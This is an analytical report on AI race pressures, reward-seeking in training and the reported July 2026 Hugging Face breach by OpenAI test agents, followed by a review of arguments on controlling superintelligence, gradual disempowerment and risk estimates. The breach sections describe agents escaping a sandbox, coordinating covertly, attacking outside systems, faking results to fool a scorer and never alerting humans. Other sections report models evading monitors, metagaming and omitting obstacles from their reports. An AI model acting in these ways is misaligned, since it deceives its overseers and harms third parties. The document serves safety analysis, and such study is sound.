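On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. In a post that Curi and colleagues quote, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. But he believed the company was "trying its best". He and Coxon disagree partly about what a company can do on its own. Someone who thinks Anthropic's rivals would carry on regardless can agree with Coxon about the danger and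 still think it is better to stay.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which gives that reply some support.

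Coxon's resignation is good evidence that at least one person inside Anthropic thought rivalry was driving the company's decisions, and Hubinger's response makes it hard to dismiss as a personal grievance. But in the post, Coxon doesn't name a particular safeguard that Anthropic dropped because of OpenAI. Robinson complained of a broken culture, which can have many causes besides competition. People who resign in protest are also more worried than most of their colleagues, and people who stay have reasons to think well of their employer.

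The companies' leaders have come close to confirming Coxon's account of the pressure, though not his judgement of their conduct. Two days before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The following weekend, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI agreed within a day. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says the companies seem to see their position as a prisoner's dilemma.

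Martin also points to pressure from investors, which would exist even without rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, so for a time the company did not have to answer to public shareholders. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later. It would still face pressure from its new shareholders even if it reached an agreement with its competitors.

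## Do the pressures on developers already show in how their systems behave?

Pressure from customers, rivals and investors may affect how AI systems behave as well as what companies decide. Customers pay for agents that finish tasks, so developers have a reason to reward agents in training for finishing them. That training strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, which can include breaking rules. Researchers have tested whether such training produces systems that try to satisfy whatever scores them. The evidence that customer demand drives the training is less direct, and comes mostly from what companies sell and how they describe their aims.

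### How finishing tasks can become pleasing the grader

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls models that can work persistently for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks". It also trains its agents to divide work among themselves to finish faster. Customers have good reason to want both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that developers train their models heavily on coding. Coding suits this training because a grader, a program that scores an AI system's work, can check automatically whether the code passes its tests.

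A grader scores what a system did, not why it did it. Suppose one coding agent tries to give users what they need, and another tries to work out what the grader checks. As long as the grader rewards what users need, both agents write the same code and earn the same score. If the tests miss something, the second agent can take a shortcut and score higher. Højmark and colleagues use the term "reward-seeking" for a system acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

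Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. If a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training tasks and they all involve building websites, an agent can practise a website trick 10,000 times. If the tasks are spread equally across 100 kinds of work, the agent can practise that trick only 100 times, but it can still use all 10,000 tasks to practise working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* argues for the same effect with a simple mathematical model.

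*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If they are right, demand for agents that can do any kind of office work would encourage reward-seeking, because developers need varied training to build them. The link to demand is an inference, since they tested the framework on models in training and didn't study customers.

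### Did o3 learn to side with its grader?

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo and OpenAI, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about what its grader wanted would change its behaviour. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, because a capable model may recognise a test if it is simply told what the grader wants. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader, they would write in different styles.

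The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. The versions differed much less when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The training therefore seems to have made o3 more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to the documents in general.

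In another test, with higher stakes than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
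| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the later version broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nine times in ten. This is encouraging because it suggests that better grading can produce better behaviour. But a model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading it, or that the grader can't detect dishonesty.

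The study doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI sold would behave, because the versions tested had no safety training. The promise test also compares only two versions, and the strength of the trend in the coding tests varied by task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer had published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Training on checkable tasks therefore probably doesn't automatically make a model seek reward, though one other model can't show whether the difference comes from the amount of training, its variety or something else.

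Højmark and colleagues also list signs of reward-seeking in other models. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In tests before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

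### The attack on Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

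OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model.

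Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system that supplied software, and they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that system. Online, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and they used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

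The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used an account at another company and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider. They compromised research systems inside OpenAI, but the company reports no effect on customer data or its products. Nothing in these reports suggests damage near $1.4 billion, the minimum for Stix and colleagues' category of bounded loss of control.

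The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting to communicate. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they searched for a way to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most were looking mainly for information about the scorer. In either case, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as intended.

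### How people noticed, and how it ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It then shut down the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

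OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared software system crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were sending each other messages again the next day.

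OpenAI may have resumed so soon because it was in a hurry, or because its staff thought they had fixed an ordinary security problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and its technical report does not attribute the decision to resume to competition. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess how OpenAI handled the incident.

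### What had training rewarded?

OpenAI's review of its training records gives the most direct evidence that training strengthened this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools couldn't set one. It gained full control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

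OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common in one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. These findings support the claim that training can favour systems that break rules to satisfy a grader. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

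Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks, or gave up their remaining chance of success, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. Many had also been sharing information without asking for anything in return. OpenAI suspects that the agents' tendency to cooperate came from training them to work in teams, where they benefit from helping each other.

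The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined, only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

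Agents faked results in at least 7 per cent of the records, all in what appeared to be small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign of attempts to deceive people. But they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the records, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes and could have misled them.

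### Agents at work inside AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone's knowledge, and that they might have had a reason to try.

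METR judged only that this could happen. A few months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on a project that the company discovered only after the attack was over. The incident doesn't exactly match what METR described, because OpenAI had started these agents itself and knew the test was running. But it makes METR's judgement much harder to dismiss as speculation.

### Evidence that behaviour can improve

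The instructions and software around a model can greatly affect how often it compromises systems outside its task. After the incident, OpenAI tested this with agents in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

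The training method that strengthened cheating in the research model can also strengthen good conduct, if developers reward it. OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations, and the models did better on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended to kinds of work that the training hadn't covered, and lasted when testers pressured the models to misbehave.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions substantially reduced these omissions.

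It is hard to tell how far the improvement would carry over to real work. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the situation a model is working in. A model that does this might behave well because it has better aims or because it expects to be scored. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they predict different behaviour once the model thinks the scoring has stopped.

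Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders. Their own method may help distinguish between the two explanations, since it changes what a model believes about its grader without telling it that it is being tested.

### How much can commercial incentives explain?

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence of misalignment. Agents pursued a passing score by means their developers had not intended, and often recognised that these means were unintended. The attack is much weaker evidence about commercial incentives, because a flawed grader can cause the same problem without any customers or competitors. A university laboratory that rewarded agents for copying answers would presumably see copying too. A decade ago, before it had a commercial product, OpenAI was studying reward hacking, in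 which a system earns reward without doing the task as intended.

Commercial demand probably made the problem worse by encouraging developers to build agents that persist and work well together. In ExploitGym, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that gave up sooner would have been safer there, but less useful to a customer with a difficult problem.

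Speed may matter too. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A developer with more time could find and fix more broken tasks before they reward an agent for getting around a limit. But showing that competition made OpenAI skip such repairs would require comparing how carefully it checked its tasks under more and less pressure from rivals.

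The safeguards were also strongest in the products customers used. OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for some time but paid less attention to the agents in its research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This fits the idea that companies guard best against failures their customers would see, although OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards from a test of what its models could do.

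Customers who can't tell a faked test result from a real one will pay for both, so they can also have the same effect as a flawed grader.

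## Can AI built to give its owner power stay under that owner's control?

People were able to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody could do the same to superintelligence. If so, companies and governments are racing to build something the winner couldn't use. He says whoever built it first "would not control or possess it for long if at all", and the system would absorb power from people instead of giving it to them.

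Aguirre defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. *Control Inversion* gives three reasons to expect people to lose these abilities. First, controlling a system is a contest, and people would lose to a system that was faster and better at strategy. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and deeply for people to direct it. Third, developers who are racing and under pressure to delegate won't apply strict controls properly.

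Aguirre allows that people might control a superintelligence if its developers extended its abilities very gradually and proved mathematically how it would behave. Developers would have to reverse almost all their current priorities to do this. The argument is therefore strongest as a prediction about AI built as companies build it now.

### Would a superintelligent system resist its owner?

The usual reason to expect AI to resist its owner's control is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), points out that AI could gain power without people losing any. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients who recover. But people would lose power if an AI system gained power over them or took resources they needed.

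How much power a system takes depends largely on its goals. Bales contrasts a system that advises on one stock trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has no need to run civilisation, but the second might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Companies want agents that can spend weeks on open-ended assignments, which favours agents with broader goals, although these assignments are still limited in time.

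Bales also argues that a system would have reason to dominate people only if its abilities fell in a "Goldilocks zone", where it was strong enough to overpower people but still needed their labour or could be threatened by their interference. Even then, trade might serve it better than force, because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled and might ally with some AI systems against others. A system far above the zone could ignore people, but it might also take the land and energy they depend on. Bales considers the arguments for the most extreme outcomes speculative.

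In the forum essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Similarly, people protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of wiping them out, and rarely think about plankton. Greater ability would also make cooperation and avoidance easier, so Brennan-Marquez doesn't expect it to make extermination more likely. For example, an AI system that needed energy could seize the power grid, but it could also invent a better source.

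One weakness of the comparison with other species is that most species that live peacefully alongside people barely interact with them, whereas a developer keeps retraining its AI systems and can switch them off. Brennan-Marquez also accepts that indifference can be deadly, as human indifference has been for many rainforest species.

None of these peaceful outcomes leaves the owner in charge. A superintelligence that looked after people as beekeepers look after bees would not take orders from them. If a company spent $100 billion on a superintelligence that ignored everyone and devoted itself to Go, the company would have lost control of it even if nobody came to harm. Brennan-Marquez gives reasons to doubt that losing control would mean extinction, but no reason to expect owners to keep control.

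### Can a slow owner direct a fast system?

Even if the system doesn't resist at all, its owner may be too slow to control it. Aguirre compares the owner to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. A year at the company feels like about a week to the chief executive, and nearly 17 days pass there during eight hours' sleep. Well-meaning staff start working around the boss because they can't wait for answers. Anthropic's Jack Clark, in *Import AI 435* (2025), calls this "quite persuasive". Aguirre also imagines a loyal AGI whose creator is a potted fern that can answer one question a week.

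Control usually survives a large gap in ability. Patients can't operate on themselves, but they can refuse surgery. Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), explains that governments can delegate to expert bodies such as central banks because they can monitor the results and take the power back. Rost thinks a large enough gap between an AI and its overseers would undermine this arrangement, because the AI would understand them far better than they understood it.

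The table applies Aguirre's five requirements to a system that is much faster than its owner but fully cooperative.

| What control requires | Can the owner still do it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system | Only partly, because an explanation short enough to read leaves most of the work out |
| Change its goals | Yes, if the owner learns enough to see that they need changing |
| Set boundaries | Yes, for dangers the owner can foresee |
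| Override its decisions | Yes, if the system waits before acting |
| Shut it down | Yes, if the owner can manage without it |

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines this kind of cooperation as following a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. It shows that an ideal system of this kind would shut down when it should and avoid harming its user. Control therefore doesn't require the owner to be as fast as the system. But the definition doesn't include a method for training such a system, and inappropriate influence is hard to identify when the owner knows only what the system reports. If the system summarizes a year's work in one page, its choice of what to include may determine what the owner decides, even if it isn't trying to mislead.

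Making the system wait for its owner's decisions would help the owner keep control. Suppose it works 50 times as fast as people, so it does two weeks' work in under seven hours. If it then waits a day for its owner's decision, it still works about 11 times as fast as people overall. The owner keeps most of the benefit of speed and can stop any project before it goes far.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses simulations to make a similar point. Experiments take time however clever the researcher is, and institutions can add delays by requiring permission at important steps. In the simulations, these delays reduce the advantage of highly intelligent systems the most, because such systems waste little time otherwise.

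But in the example of the system that waits a day, a rival's system that never waited would work more than four times as fast as the careful owner's. A gap in speed doesn't by itself prevent an owner from controlling a cooperative system, but keeping control slows the work, which puts careful owners at a competitive disadvantage.

### Could other AI systems do the supervising?

Owners can use other AI systems to help them supervise a powerful one. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the real contest would be between AI systems with long-term plans and people helped by AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. They think the world is too chaotic for even brilliant long-term plans to work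 reliably, so they doubt that the fully automated company would have a large advantage.

They support this with Swedish data showing that chief executives of large companies had scored lower than doctors on cognitive tests but earned three times as much. Intelligence may therefore matter less in leadership than in some other jobs. But the groups' average scores differed by less than half a standard deviation, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system far more intelligent than any person. Speed also matters in a chaotic world, because when nobody can plan far ahead, whoever reacts first to a surprise has the advantage.

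When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was still a leading example of AI, and training by reward had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use this kind of training to build agents for long tasks. The same model can check a few lines of code or run a project for days, so it has become harder to rely on AI that has only short-term goals.

AI supervisors help most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. Adding a second, equally accurate monitor with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the misses to one in 10,000, while adding a copy of the first would make no difference. Models from the same company share much of their training, so a monitor may have the same faults as the system it watches.

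The Hugging Face incident offers mixed evidence. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its automatic reviewer could have caught most of the dangerous actions, but none of the agents that investigators examined had alerted a human. Nobody had assigned those agents to supervise the others, so their silence is better evidence about whether agents will voluntarily report each other than about how well dedicated monitors work.

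Rost worries that separate institutions could also fail together, because each would depend on the same ability to understand the system. If courts, auditors and legislators all relied on one company's AI to explain what another system was doing, they could miss the same problem.

### How could people lose control without a revolt?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power. The paper argues that societies serve people's interests partly because voters and consumers make deliberate choices and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, companies have less reason to pay people, who then have less money to influence what companies produce. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits also have less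 reason to listen to citizens. The paper compares these governments to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

They distinguish two degrees of this loss. In the milder one, people might become richer while losing influence over an economy increasingly devoted to AI, and their prosperity could hide the change at first. In the more severe one, people might be unable to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

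Competition would drive the process, because organisations that delegate more to AI would outperform those that keep people in charge. Delegation could spread even if no company changed its own policy. If companies that delegate heavily started with 10 per cent of a market and grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 5 per cent, the heavy delegators would have nearly half the market after ten years and almost 90 per cent after twenty.

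Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that when systems vary and compete, those that last tend to pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Behaving selfishly in this sense doesn't require a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI system as behaving selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

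People do much of the selecting, which weakens this argument. Dog breeders favoured obedience, and customers who reject disobedient agents do the same. Selection is more worrying when it favours traits that customers don't notice, or that they want despite the long-term danger, such as the ability to work unsupervised.

Workers may face competition from AI before it can replace them entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that they will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams work more cheaply but their output reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even with a person involved in every job.

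### A company that can't go back

In a hypothetical example, a food distributor has annual sales of $2 billion, a profit of $60 million and 200 planners who decide what to buy. The company and its rivals adopt AI at the same pace. Competition makes them pass all the savings on to customers, so the company's profit stays at $60 million. The last column of the table shows what its profit would be if it went back to human planners while its rivals kept using AI.

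| Year | What the AI does | Planners left | Annual saving from AI | Annual profit if the company alone goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests orders | 180 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 3 | Places orders | 40 | $40 million | $20 million |
| 6 | Negotiates contracts with suppliers' AI systems | 5 | $90 million | $30 million loss |

The AI has never disobeyed an order. In year 6 the board can still switch it off, but shops would soon run out of food, because five planners can't do the work of 200. The board can also reject any contract, but nobody on the staff can tell which ones to reject. *Keep the Future Human* describes a chief executive or military commander in this position, whose job might shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". A commander would be even less free to go back, because being slower than the enemy could mean defeat.

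*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes between having the authority to shut a system down and having an acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. Mowshowitz writes more bluntly in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it have lost it.

### Can people take decisions back?

The distributor could keep the option of returning to human planners if it planned ahead. By having people run a tenth of the business, it would give up roughly a tenth of the saving, or $9 million in year 6. That is 15 per cent of its profit, but the planners would stay in practice and could train others. Instead of having people approve every action, the distributor could follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which suggests limited permissions, automated monitoring and emergency procedures that staff have tested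 in advance.

An industry can also afford a reversal that would ruin a single company. If every distributor went back to human planners in year 6, each could cover the extra $90 million by raising prices by 4.5 per cent. Customers would notice, but no distributor would lose business to a rival that still used AI. The companies would need time to train planners, but the main obstacle would be getting them all to act together.

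Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people with AI and earn more. A government might also fear that reversing course would leave its country weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues know of no plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process, and they don't think aligning individual AI systems would be enough.

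Their mechanism is plausible, but they don't show that it would outpace people's efforts to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted technological progress. An accident could interrupt that progress and show people how dependent they had become, but its timing would matter a great deal. If the distributor's AI failed badly in year 1, the company's planners could take over within days, but by year 6 the same failure might cause shortages and leave the company no choice but to repair the AI and keep using it.

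### What if control succeeds?

An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly could be dangerous to everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) quotes the philosopher Simon Friederich, who warns that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". They could use it to seize control of a country by force, or to manipulate its population into accepting them as leaders.

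Even dictators currently depend on other people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A general planning a coup with 10,000 soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey, but a general with 10,000 robots running copies of one AI system only has to control that system's instructions. AI could then help a ruler stay in power, because AI surveillance might detect protests before they began, and AI officials wouldn't build up power of their own or object on moral grounds.

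An AI system that refused illegal orders would restore part of this protection, but its owner would have less control over it. Aguirre notes that ChatGPT won't design poisons even for an OpenAI employee. Such refusals protect the public only if the owner can't easily remove them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful customer may object to limits set by someone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a tradeoff. All else equal, better alignment makes it less likely that AGI will take over but more likely that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe, because a person with a long, complicated plan needs a system that will carry it out reliably. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system takes over and a 2 per cent chance that a small group uses it to take over. Better alignment might change these chances to 5 and 10 per cent, reducing the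 total from 22 to 15 per cent. But if it raised the small group's chance to 20 per cent, with the AI's chance still at 5, the total would rise to 25.

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but the same methods can train a model to assist with those requests. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which introduced a method that uses an AI system's feedback in place of people's, acknowledges that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A small amount of extra training can also remove a model's refusals.

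The tradeoff can be avoided. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that developers could align AGI with the interests of everyone it affects, or give it goals with clear limits. They also distinguish a system that shares only its owner's current goals from one that keeps following the owner as those goals change. The first would be less useful for a long plot, but it could end up misaligned. These approaches give the owner less power than complete obedience would, so an owner who wants power has a reason to reject them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore particularly emphasize good governance.

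Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks that arguments about whether AI would "go rogue" distract people from the more basic danger of how much power superintelligence would give to whoever used it. People who find a rogue AI implausible may wrongly conclude there is little to fear. Nielsen also worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

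### Why a rival's obedient AI is a reason to race

A country that solved the control problem might frighten its rivals more. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a government has reason to worry when a rival is close to building extremely powerful AI, because the AI threatens everyone if the rival can't control it and threatens any adversary that is further behind if the rival can. That adversary then has a reason to speed up, steal the technology or attack the project.

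In Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries, better control could encourage a race. If better control methods reduced the danger's harm to each country from 30 to 10, the trust dilemma in the earlier example would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that might have trusted each other to be careful would then both accelerate.

An obedient AI system would also make winning more valuable and losing more frightening. If the difference in value between coming first and coming second doubled from 80 to 160, the gain from accelerating against a careful rival would rise from 20 to 40 before counting the danger. Accelerating would then be worthwhile even if the danger still subtracted 30. Research on control can therefore make a race safer while making countries more willing to start one.

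If Aguirre is right that nobody could control superintelligence, and governments came to believe it, they would lose much of their reason to race. In Tan's model too, a state may decide against launching AGI if it learns that control is unlikely to work. But in a race between two governments, both would have to be convinced. If one still expected to control its system, the other would have to prepare for the possibility that its rival could.

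## How likely is loss of control, and how much depends on the race?

Published estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster range from almost zero to near certainty. Part of the spread is real disagreement, but people are also answering different questions. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects experts' figures for "p(doom)", an informal name for the chance that advanced AI ends badly. It finds that the figures answer at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and simply whether things will go very badly.

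### What the estimates measure

Some estimates also depend on how people respond to the danger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives separate figures for several levels of political will to prevent an AI takeover. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates the likelihood of a different danger, in which AI obeys its owners and fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

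| Source | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | An outcome as bad as human extinction | Varied with the question | 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | More than 10% |
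| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Companies develop AI at full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Auditors can halt unsafe development in the US | About 40% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | From the most political will to almost none | 7% to 75% |
| Torges, 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives this century and does what its owners intend | About 23% |

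Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they estimate different probabilities. Carlsmith's 10 per cent covers the years to 2070, the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent assumes development at full speed, and Torges's 23 per cent assumes that developers have solved alignment.

Estimates that look far apart can also be compatible. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 per cent, and thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure. There is also no agreed point at which a takeover begins. The AI Futures Project suggests early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. It would be easier to agree that a late sign had occurred, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before then.

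The figures are all judgements, because there are no past cases to count. Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability: 65 per cent that the technology becomes possible, 80 that there are strong incentives to build it, 40 that safe versions are much harder to build, 65 that very costly power-seeking occurs, 40 that this permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and 95 that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. The result is sensitive to each judgement. Raising both 40 per cent figures to 60, for example, would give nearly 12 per cent. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and more than doubled it a year later.

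A survey depends less on one person's judgement, but people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no number, arguing that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that agents can break out of a test, but not how often such a failure would become permanent. It makes most sense to treat the figures as informed people's opinions, which are good reason to take the danger seriously but aren't reliable enough for fine calculations.

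### What the 75 and 40 per cent figures assume

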